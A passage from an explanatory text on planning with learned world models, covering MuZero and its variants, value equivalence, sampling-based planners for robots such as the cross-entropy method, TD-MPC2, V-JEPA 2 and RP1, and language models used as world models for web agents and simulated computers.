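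MuZero grew out of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero's search used a simulator of the game's actual rules, which supplied the legal moves, the position after each move and whether the game had ended. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced this simulator with a learned model so that the same kind of search could work where nobody can write down the rules.

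### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The representation function h turns past observations into a latent state s⁰. For Go it takes the last eight board positions, for chess the last 100 (so that the model can predict draws), and for Atari games the last 32 frames and actions. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes any latent state and outputs a value v and a policy p, which gives each action a probability. The superscript k counts imagined steps and the subscript t counts real ones.

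Only h receives observations. After h produces the first latent state, g computes each later one from the previous latent state and an action, as Dreamer's dynamics predictor does in imagination. Unlike Dreamer's predictor, g is deterministic, so a given action in a given latent state always leads to the same next state.

### The search behind one move

To choose a move in Go, MuZero uses the function h to encode the position as s⁰, the root of a tree. Each node is a latent state, and each branch is an action. MuZero grows the tree by Monte Carlo tree search, which favors branches that look promising or that it has hardly tried. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

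A simulation starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches an action the search has not tried. There, g computes the reward and the next latent state, and f computes a policy and a value for that state, which joins the tree as a new node. The search then goes back up the path and, for each action, adds the discounted rewards that followed to the discounted value of the new node. It includes this total in the action's running average, Q. If an action has an average of 0.5 after ten visits and the next simulation through it returns 0.9, the average becomes (10 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.54. MuZero uses the learned value of the new node, where older forms of tree search played random moves from the node to estimate its value, so each simulation needs only one call to g and one to f.

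At every node along the way, the search picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the action's average value so far, which MuZero rescales to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the prior, the probability that f assigned to the action when the search added the node. N(a) is the number of times the search has taken the action from this node, and "total visits" is the sum of N(a) over all actions at the node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly, reaching about 1.29 after 800 visits.

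In this example, a node has two actions and c = 1.25. Action A has a Q of 0.5, a prior of 0.2 and 10 visits, while action B has a Q of 0.4, a prior of 0.8 and 5 visits. The visits total 15, and √15 ≈ 3.87.

- A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3.87 / 11 ≈ 0.59
- B: 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3.87 / 6 ≈ 1.05

The search explores B next, although A has the better average, because the prior favours B and the search has tried it less. Together these give B a bonus that shrinks with each visit to B. If both averages stayed the same, the search would keep choosing B until B had 25 visits, then return to A.

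After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its real action using the visit counts at the root. An action collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well as its exploration bonus shrinks, so one lucky estimate has little influence. The probability of each action is proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is its visit count and a lower temperature T favours the most-visited action more strongly. If three actions have 480, 240 and 80 visits, T = 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With T = 0.25, the first action gets 94%. In Atari games, MuZero lowers T from 1 to 0.25 over the course of training, so it explores less as training progresses.

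### Learning from the search

MuZero stores each step of the game with the results of its search: the share of visits that each action received, π, and the search's estimate of the position's value, ν. To train, it picks a stored position, encodes it with h, and runs g forward for K = 5 steps along the actions that it actually took. It then compares the predictions at each step with what happened. In the form that Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, use, the loss is

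L = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ)] + Σ (k = 1 to 5) ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + w‖θ‖².

The terms ℓᵖ, ℓᵛ and ℓʳ measure the errors in policy, value and reward, and the last term discourages large network weights.

| Prediction | Target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Policy pᵏ | πₜ₊ₖ | Visit shares from the search at that later step |
| Value vᵏ | zₜ₊ₖ | Board games: the final result (−1, 0 or +1). Atari: ten real rewards, then the search's value estimate |
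| Reward rᵏ | uₜ₊ₖ | The reward the environment actually gave (board games omit this term) |

For Atari, the value target is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀.

The policy target, which is the share of search visits each action receives, drives the improvement. The search starts from the network's prior but also looks ahead, so these shares usually make a better policy than the prior alone. Training moves the prior towards them, which gives the next search a better starting point. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, describe this as one process of policy improvement inside another. The search improves the policy for a single position, and training spreads the improvement to the whole network.

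MuZero's three networks are trained together to predict the right policy, value and reward. The latent state sᵏ can take any form that leads to those predictions, because no term in the loss compares it with the position that the game reached after k moves.

### The results of 2019

MuZero reached AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where it did less computation per node of the search tree. It learned how each game works from the outcomes of its own play, except that the environment supplied the list of legal moves at the root of each search. Deeper in the tree there was no such list, but the network quickly learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occur. The search also continued past the end of an imagined game, where the model was trained to keep predicting the same result.

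MuZero set a record median score of 2,041% on 57 Atari games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. MuZero used 20 billion frames of play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, reached 731% with 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent on that amount of data. MuZero Reanalyze searches positions from stored games again with its latest networks, which gives it better training targets without new play.

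The median does not show that MuZero scored below the human tester in six games and got no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. An agent that never earns a reward has only zeros as its reward and value targets, so a model like MuZero's has very little to learn from.

MuZero's Atari record also left unclear how much the search contributed, because *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) soon matched it with an agent that learns a model but acts without deep search.

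### Why a model can be wrong about the picture and right about the plan

The principle behind MuZero's model is value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a formal definition. It starts from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which one can apply to any function v that assigns a number to each state:

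T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)], with the action from π.

This calculation may give a different result with a model than with the environment. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way.

For example, a lamp in the corridor from the first section shines red or green at random at each step and has no effect on the doors or the prizes. Model 1 gives each colour a probability of one half. Model 2 predicts green every time, so half of its imagined camera images would show the wrong colour. Both models still predict a return of 5 for going left from cell 1 and 8.1 for going right, so an agent using either model goes right.

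The two models are equivalent for policies that ignore the lamp and functions that depend only on the cell, but not for a function that is 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Model 1 gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Model 2 gives 0. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left.

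Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, then proposed a weaker requirement, that a model only has to give the correct value function for each policy in the set. Many different models can meet this requirement even when the set contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that an optimal policy in any of those models is also optimal in the real environment. In a small grid world of four rooms, they found such a model with diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. It still gives every policy its correct value because its errors cancel out.

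A value-equivalent model can use its capacity for what matters to the decision. In a 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and compared two ways of training them on small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole. They compared standard training, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, with training for value equivalence. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. Standard training has to compromise between all the details of the environment, so it can miss a model that would be exactly right for planning, even when the network is able to represent one.

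DreamerV2 probably did poorly in Video Pinball because the ball is only one pixel. MuZero's loss weights such a ball by how much it affects rewards and values. MuZero scored about 982,000 in that game, against 18,000 for the human tester. But it also trained on far more gameplay than DreamerV2, so the scores do not show how much of the difference between the two systems came from the loss.

### What the latent states contain

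MuZero has no decoder, so nobody can read its latent states directly. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero agents with an added decoder on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. Adding it did not change playing strength much overall. The decoder accurately rebuilt the stones in familiar board positions, but it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and left out the ball in Breakout. The imagined boards stayed close to the real game even after long sequences of moves, while the imagined Atari images stayed close for about five steps, the length that MuZero trains on.

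The latent state may still encode the ball's position even though the decoder left the ball out, because a decoder can fail to draw a small object whose position is encoded in another form. The decoder's loss also helped shape the latent states in this experiment, so an ordinary MuZero, which is trained without that loss, may keep less visual detail.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, avoided that second problem by preventing the decoder from influencing the latent states. In Chaser, a maze game, ordinary MuZero's latent state held the character's precise position at the current step but lost it over five imagined steps. When they let the reconstruction loss shape the latent states, the model could follow the character over several steps. The character's position surely matters for the score, so the ordinary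 model had lost relevant information.

### The cost of leaving things out

A value-equivalent model depends on the reward it learned from. Suppose the reward for leaving by the side door while the lamp is red changes to 20. An agent with Model 1 can update the reward and plan again, but Model 2 is useless for this decision because it never predicts a red lamp. The corridor table in the first section kept knowledge of the world separate from the task, and MuZero loses part of that advantage.

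Anand and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. They trained MuZero on a set of tasks, then measured its success on new tasks with different reward functions before any further training. They compared it with an otherwise similar model-free agent.

| Training set | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| 10 tasks | Model-free | 85.2% | 6.8% |
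| 45 tasks | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| 45 tasks | Model-free | 55.9% | 10.8% |

MuZero transferred better than the model-free agent, but still poorly. Anand and colleagues suggest that its model may over-represent whatever mattered in the training tasks, and that value-equivalent models "may be poorly suited to task generalization". Their results are also consistent with other explanations. If missing detail were the main problem, adding image reconstruction should have helped, but success on new tasks barely changed (25.0% and 18.5%). The agents' experience came from the old tasks, and they would have had to discover the new reward by trial and error.

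Extra training signals did help when the reward stayed much the same and only the surroundings changed. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, MuZero's average score on unseen levels was 0.50, where 1 is the maximum. Adding image reconstruction raised it to 0.57, and two losses that made the model predict features of future latent states raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. The model had apparently learned too little about how these games work from rewards and values alone.

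The model also depends on the policies that produced its training data. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss reduces its error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy it currently follows. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. To narrow this gap, they stored earlier policies with their value functions and trained the model on those as well, which slightly improved results on the Atari games.

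In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on three tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout) and compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true ones. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. This is a problem for planning, which is meant to find better actions than the agent's usual ones. The prior in the search rule reduces these errors somewhat by steering simulations towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, but it also makes it harder to find a good plan that is very different from past behaviour.

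### Extensions of MuZero

Several later versions remove restrictions of the original. One restriction is that g predicts a single next state for each action. In a dice game, a player needs to consider different replies to different rolls, but MuZero's tree has no separate branches for the rolls. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which adds these branches by splitting each step in two. The action leads to an "afterstate", the situation just before the chance event, and the possible chance outcomes branch from there.

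The original search also has to consider every possible action at a node, which is impossible when an action is the exact angle of a robot's joint. Sampled MuZero, which Hubert and colleagues introduced in 2021, samples a small number of actions and searches only among those. More probable actions are sampled more often, so the method corrects for each action's probability of being sampled. Otherwise the search would count the policy's preferences twice. Hubert and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots and to Go, where it still played well when it considered only a small fraction of the possible moves.

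Gumbel MuZero addresses searches with few simulations. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, show that searching only the most probable actions can be worse than sampling from the prior without searching. Suppose three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the prior gives an average value of 0.2. An agent with only two simulations might try the two most probable actions and take the better one, but it then gets 0 every time because it never tries the third.

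Gumbel MuZero instead adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the prior probabilities and tries the actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling actions from the prior without repeats. In the example, the third action is among the two candidates about 49% of the time. The agent then picks the candidate with the best combination of its original random number, its prior probability and the value the search found for it. Danihelka and colleagues proved that, if the search evaluates the candidates correctly, the result is on average at least as good as following the prior.

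With more simulations, the search narrows the candidates in rounds. Given 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it divides about 50 simulations among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining eight, and continues until one is left. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that the training target has to change too, because most actions receive no visits in a small search and visit shares are therefore a poor guide. Gumbel MuZero instead uses the estimated values of the actions it tried and uses the value network to help estimate the others. Danihelka and colleagues trained it on 9×9 Go with as few as two simulations per move. With many simulations, it performed about as well as the original MuZero.

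EfficientZero, from 2021, reduces the amount of real experience that MuZero needs. It adds a loss that pulls each imagined latent state towards the encoding of the observation that followed, so the model also learns from steps without reward. This moves away from pure value equivalence, though the model still doesn't have to generate images. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control, which the original could not handle, and reported scores well above DreamerV3's in several domains, with limits of 50,000 to 200,000 interactions.

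### MuZero's standing in 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2025 modify MuZero's search. The standard search runs its simulations one after another, which is slow, so *TransZero* uses a transformer to expand parts of the tree in parallel. *OptionZero* learns "options", sequences of actions that the search can treat as a single step, which lets it look further ahead with the same number of simulations.

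Gumbel search is also used in settings that need no learned model. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* uses Gumbel AlphaZero, the version that works with given rules, as does *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (October 2026) in its board-game experiments. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) combines the Gumbel method with an exact geometric simulator. When an exact simulator is available and fast enough, a learned model only adds errors, so MuZero's learned model is most useful where no such simulator exists.

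Tree search now has strong competition even on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes agents with transformer world models that outperform other model-based and model-free methods without lookahead search.

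## How do robots and other agents with continuous actions choose a plan?

MuZero can build a search tree because a board game has a limited number of moves, but a robot arm's commands vary continuously. One command may consist of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. Even with only five settings for each number, there would be 5⁷ = 78,125 possible commands at every step. Planners for such machines therefore usually don't build a tree. They adjust a whole sequence of actions at once, looking for the sequence with the best imagined result.

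The standard way to do this is model-predictive control. At every time step, the agent goes through the same loop:

1. Encode the latest observation as a latent state.
2. Propose many sequences of H actions.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model, usually without generating images.
4. Score each imagined rollout, for example by adding up the predicted rewards.
5. Use the scores to propose better sequences, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
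6. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, observe what happens and start again.

H is the planning horizon. Each new plan starts from real data, so if a cup slips in the gripper, the next camera image shows the slip and the next plan can allow for it.

### The cross-entropy method

The agent needs a rule for improving its proposals. PlaNet, the predecessor of Dreamer, uses the cross-entropy method, as Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet keeps a Gaussian for each number in the action sequence, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and moves these Gaussians towards the sequences that score well:

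1. Set every μ to 0 and every σ to 1.
2. Sample J action sequences from the Gaussians.
3. Roll out each sequence in the model and add up its predicted rewards.
4. Keep the K best sequences.
5. Set each μ and σ to the mean and standard deviation of those K sequences.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until I rounds are complete, then return μ for the first action.

For example, a puck rests at position 0 on a frictionless track, and the agent has two pushes to bring it to rest at position 1. Each push adds to the puck's speed, and the puck then moves by its new speed. After pushes a₁ and a₂, the model predicts a final speed of a₁ + a₂ and a final position of 2a₁ + a₂. The cost of a plan is its distance from position 1 plus the size of the remaining speed. Here are six sampled candidates:

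| Candidate | a₁ | a₂ | Final position | Final speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −1.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| F | −1.0 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −1.2 | 4.4 |

With K = 2, the planner keeps A and B. The Gaussian for the first push now has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the one for the second push has a mean of −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The plan made of the two means has a cost of 0.1, lower than that of any candidate. In the next round, the planner samples around this plan and gets closer to the best one, which is to push with 1 and brake with −1.

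PlaNet evaluates thousands of action sequences at every time step. It has no policy or value network, so it chooses every action through this search. On simulated control tasks, it clearly outperformed A3C, a model-free agent, with about 200 times less interaction with the environment on average.

### A value at the end of a short rollout

PlaNet's score ignores everything that happens after step H. A longer horizon captures more of the future, but it gives the planner more numbers to search over and the model more steps to get wrong. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, instead keep the rollout short and add a learned value at its end:

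score = Σ (h = 0 to H − 1) γʰR(z_h, a_h) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H).

R is the predicted reward for taking action a_h in latent state z_h. Q estimates the total future reward from the last imagined state and action onwards. The corridor agent used the same method when it stopped after two steps and added the value of cell 3.

TD-MPC2 also improves the start of its search by taking some candidates from a learned policy and basing the initial Gaussians on the previous plan, shifted by one step. PlaNet instead starts from zero each time to avoid getting stuck on a poor plan. TD-MPC2 then updates the Gaussians with an average weighted toward better sequences, a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI).

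TD-MPC2's world model learns to predict rewards, values and the encoder's latent state for the next observation, without using a decoder. Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks with the same hyperparameters, and it generally did better than DreamerV3 and the model-free algorithm SAC.

### A goal image in place of a reward

TD-MPC2 needs a reward signal for each task it learns. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses a picture of the desired result instead. The system is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), meaning it predicts representations of what it will see.

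In the first of two training stages, an encoder learns from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hide parts of each clip, and a predictor estimates the encoder's representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. This task would be trivial if the encoder gave every clip the same representation. To prevent that, the target representations come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights.

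In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while a new predictor with 300 million parameters learns the effects of actions from under 62 hours of robot recordings. The result is a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC. To plan, it encodes the current image as z and the goal image as z_g, and the cross-entropy method looks for actions that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

P is the predicted representation after T actions, s is the current position of the gripper, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between the two representations. The robot therefore needs a picture of the finished job, but no reward and no training on the particular task. Assran and colleagues had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

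Assran and colleagues give two reasons for predicting representations instead of pixels. The first is that a model that predicts pixels has to account for details nobody can predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, while a representation can leave them out and keep the path of a moving object. The second is that generating video is slow. They compared their model, V-JEPA 2-AC, with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to robot actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and tried ten times as many candidates. With Cosmos, the robot never picked up an object and placed it elsewhere. With V-JEPA 2-AC, it did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. The two models also differ in size, training data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what they predict.

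### Results on real robots

In that comparison, both models imagined only one action ahead. Planning this way works when every step towards the goal makes the scene look more like the goal image, but fails when the robot must first make the scene look less like it, for example by reaching away from the target to fetch a cup. For these tasks, Assran and colleagues supplied two intermediate images, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination.

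*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces those images with a second world model that predicts further ahead. It compresses each stretch of movement into a "macro-action" of four numbers and searches over these for a route to the goal. The first latent state on that route becomes the goal for the ordinary short-range planner. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) keeps a single level but enlarges the predictor to as many as eight billion parameters. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu et al., 2026) uses several levels, with a planner called RS-JEPA.

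| Source | Planner | Task and goal | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | V-JEPA 2-AC | Grasp a cup / box, one image | 20 each | 65% / 25% |
| Assran and colleagues | V-JEPA 2-AC | Pick and place a cup / box, three images | 20 each | 80% / 65% |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | V-JEPA 2-AC | Pick and place a cup / box, one image | 50 each | 0% / 0% |
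| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Two levels | Pick and place a cup / box, one image | 50 each | 70% / 60% |
| Zholus and colleagues | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Grasp / lift / pick and place, one image | – | 67% / 50% / 27% |
| He and colleagues | V-JEPA 2-AC | Six tasks, one image | 120 in total | 20% |
| He and colleagues | RS-JEPA | Six tasks, one image | 120 in total | 53% |

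The fall from 80% to 0% with the cup suggests that the intermediate images supplied much of the plan. A second level of planning can supply subgoals instead, but the level below may be unable to reach them. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, a cup blocked a drawer. The two-level planner pulled the drawer against the cup and succeeded in four of 20 trials, while RS-JEPA moved the cup first and succeeded in 12.

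The upper levels of RS-JEPA learn from real practice attempts to predict where the planner below will end up when it pursues a subgoal. Before this practice, RS-JEPA succeeded in 26 of the 120 trials, about as many as V-JEPA 2-AC. The practice raised the figure to 64. The other planners got the same number of practice episodes, which they used to update their world models.

Planning does not clearly outperform policies that map camera images and a written instruction directly to actions. In the two-level planner's tests, one such policy, π₀.₅, placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%. In Zholus and colleagues' tests, π₀.₅ beat their largest model at pick-and-place, 53% to 27%, but never lifted an object when told to. These comparisons are rough because the policies received text and the planners received images.

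Changing the representation may help too. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects and succeeded in 86.1% of trials with a simulated arm, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1.

### The cost of search

A common setting for the cross-entropy method is 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined rollouts per decision. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reduces this to nine rollouts with RP1, a planner that learns how to improve a plan.

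RP1 works on one plan at a time. It starts with every action at zero and rolls the plan out in a learned world model. A learned critic estimates how many steps the imagined final state is from the goal, and derivatives through the model show how a small change in each action would change that estimate. A small network takes the plan, the estimate and the derivatives, and outputs a correction to the plan. RP1 makes eight corrections, for a total of nine rollouts including the first. The network learns entirely inside the world model, which stays frozen. Because the network never receives the current state or the goal directly, it has to learn a rule for improving plans rather than memorise which action suits which situation.

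Sommer and Schilling tested RP1 in three simulated domains: moving between two rooms, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They compared it with the cross-entropy method, MPPI, gradient descent and two partly learned planners, DMPO and L2O-MPC. The table gives success rates with one of their two world models, LeWorldModel. All the planners use a learned critic, and the step counts give the distance to the goal.

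| Planner | Rollouts per decision | Two rooms, 100 steps | Cube, 25 steps | Cube, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 9,000 | 73.0% | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| MPPI | 9,000 | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| Gradient descent | 3,000 | 68.0% | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| DMPO | 256 | 69.3% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| L2O-MPC | 256 | 92.7% | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| RP1 | 9 | 99.3% | 92.7% | 85.3% |

The cube scores are inflated because an arm that does nothing already succeeds in 56% of the 25-step episodes and 45% of the 100-step ones. RP1's lead over the cross-entropy method is therefore larger than it seems. The thousandfold saving is relative to the cross-entropy method, the strongest competing method on the cube. In the two rooms, the closest competing method needed only 256 rollouts.

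RP1 also reduces planning time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of rollouts, because a graphics processor can run many candidates in parallel. It was 13 times faster than the cross-entropy method when one planner used the processor, and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared it.

Part of RP1's success comes from its critic. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction does not guarantee useful distances between latent states. If a latent space is stretched along one axis and the model is adjusted to match, the model's predictions stay exactly as good, but a different goal may appear closer. In the two rooms, a point just behind the wall can look close but require a long detour. At 25 steps, replacing latent distance with the critic raised the cross-entropy method from 84% to 100%, the same as RP1, but the critic made the method worse for the two-jointed arm.

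RP1 must be retrained for each world model and goal distance. He and colleagues also tested it on longer simulated tasks with a V-JEPA 2-AC world model. RP1 took 48 milliseconds per decision and succeeded in 12.5% of trials, while the ordinary search took 1,591 milliseconds and succeeded in 11.6%. RS-JEPA took 121 milliseconds and succeeded in 50.7%. Faster search did little to raise the success rate on tasks that needed good subgoals.

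Another approach keeps the usual search but starts it from a learned suggestion. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, first replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. Success on a cube task rose only from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 127 of the 139 failed episodes, neither of the two logged searches contained a candidate that would have reached the goal, so better predictions could not have helped there.

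Gao and colleagues therefore add an "intuition model", which learns from successful demonstrations which actions suit a given start and goal. The planner finds the demonstration most similar to the current situation, centres its first Gaussians on that demonstration's actions, and combines the intuition model's score with the world model's. Success on the cube task rose to 94.7% with the same number of candidates. Starting from a demonstration hurt performance with a two-jointed arm, so a separate test turns off the intuition model when its suggestions look unreliable.

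RP1 needs far fewer rollouts to improve a plan, while the intuition model uses the same number of rollouts but makes it more likely that the candidates include a good plan. A learned proposal can also save computation. When He and colleagues removed the learned proposal from RS-JEPA, the planner needed about 3,900 model evaluations per decision instead of 1,430 to reach the same success rate.

An agent that already has a good policy may not need to follow every plan its search finds. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) let a planned action replace the policy's choice only if its imagined advantage is more than twice the normal variation between repeated rollouts of the policy's plan. They use the planner only to collect training data, and the finished agent acts from its policy alone. On three simulated tasks that require precise handling, the finished agent's average success rate was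 53% with this rule, compared with 32% when the agent followed every plan during data collection. The rule does not reduce the computation needed for planning, since the agent has to complete the search before it can reject the result.

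## Can a language model serve as the world model?

The planners in the previous section use world models trained on robot recordings or simulated control tasks. A large language model has learned a good deal from text about what happens when someone clicks a button, runs a command or turns on a tap. Researchers have used this knowledge for planning in three ways. An agent can use the language model to predict the result of an action. The language model can write a simulator as a program, which the agent then runs. Researchers can also train a multimodal model, which processes images as well as text, to predict its own next latent state. All three have produced better agents in some tests, but the predictions are still unreliable, especially when an action has indirect effects.

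### One decision by a web agent

In 2023, Hao and colleagues introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), an early attempt to use a language model as a world model. RAP builds the world model from the language model's existing knowledge and leaves the decision to a separate planning algorithm (Wang, Todd and colleagues, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, 2024). Web agents, which operate websites on a person's behalf, mostly use a simpler method that the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls propose–simulate–score.

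Suppose a customer asks an agent how much she paid for shipping on her last order, and the agent is looking at her account page. The agent proposes five actions, the world model describes the page each one would lead to, and a scoring model rates the results. The scores in this example are made up.

| Candidate action | Predicted next page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Click "View" beside the newest order | Order details, with separate lines for goods, shipping and tax | 0.9 |
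| Click "My orders" | List of all orders, with totals only | 0.6 |
| Click "Reorder" | Shopping cart containing the same goods again | 0.1 |
| Search the shop for "shipping" | Products with "shipping" in their names | 0.1 |
| Click "Address book" | Saved addresses | 0.0 |

The agent clicks "View", reads the real page that appears and starts the loop again.

WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2024) prompted a language model, without extra training, to simulate each candidate action. According to the survey, its results got worse when it simulated further ahead. Another early system, WMA, had its world model describe only what would change on the web page, and scored the descriptions with a value function.

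The form of the prediction matters because one click may change only a small part of a long page. A model that writes out the whole next page buries the change in repeated text, and a short summary may leave it out. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) therefore rewards predictions that distinguish one action's outcome from another's. The world model writes a prediction for one action. A second language model, the judge, receives that prediction and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting point. The world model earns a reward if the judge picks the page that followed the action.

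On new examples, the judge was right 80.8% of the time with this model's predictions and 74.5% with those of a WebDreamer model. When the researchers trained the same base model on the same data to reproduce the full page structure, the judge was right 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing. As with MuZero's value-equivalent model, a prediction that leaves out most of the world can be more useful for choosing actions than a more complete one.

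The researchers then tested complete agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the actions in all three versions.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Proposes one action and takes it | 13.9% |
| Proposes five actions and ranks them | 21.8% |
| Proposes five, predicts each result, then ranks them | 28.5% |

The agent completed 13 more tasks when it compared alternatives and another 11 when it also predicted their results, so the predictions helped beyond the benefit of having more options. But GPT-4o is far weaker than the agents of late 2026, and the test does not show whether these stronger agents would gain as much.

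A separate test suggests that better reasoning can sometimes replace explicit prediction. A small ranking model had to put the best of five web actions first. It succeeded in 55.8% of cases without predicted pages and in 72.7% with them. WebArbiter, a ranker of similar size that had learned to write out its reasoning about the actions, reached 74.6% without predicted pages.

Choosing the best candidate action doesn't help if all the candidates are bad. The agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) can reject them. It simulates each action, and if the results look poor, it sends the reasons to the acting model, which proposes new actions.

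### Practice on a simulated computer

Those web agents use decision-time planning. A language model can also support background planning by acting as the environment in which another agent practises. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained two language models to do this on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, browsers, phones, search engines and other software. Each model reads a description of the starting state, the history and the latest command, and writes what the computer would return. Instructions can change the simulator's behaviour. If they specify a nearly full disk, for example, a large installation should fail.

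Practicing on 4,000 simulated tasks raised an agent's score on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of everyday computer work, from 65.4 to 69.7. The score rose only to 66.7 when an ordinary Qwen model simulated the tasks, so training the simulator helped.

The Qwen Team got the largest gain by having the simulator act as a search engine for fictional facts, so that the agent could not answer from memory. On WideSearch, a benchmark of real web research, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same number of training steps. The simulated engine was designed to leave full answers out of its result snippets, which taught the agent to open more pages. The live engine did not have this restriction, so some of the simulator's advantage probably came from the added difficulty rather than from accurate imitation.

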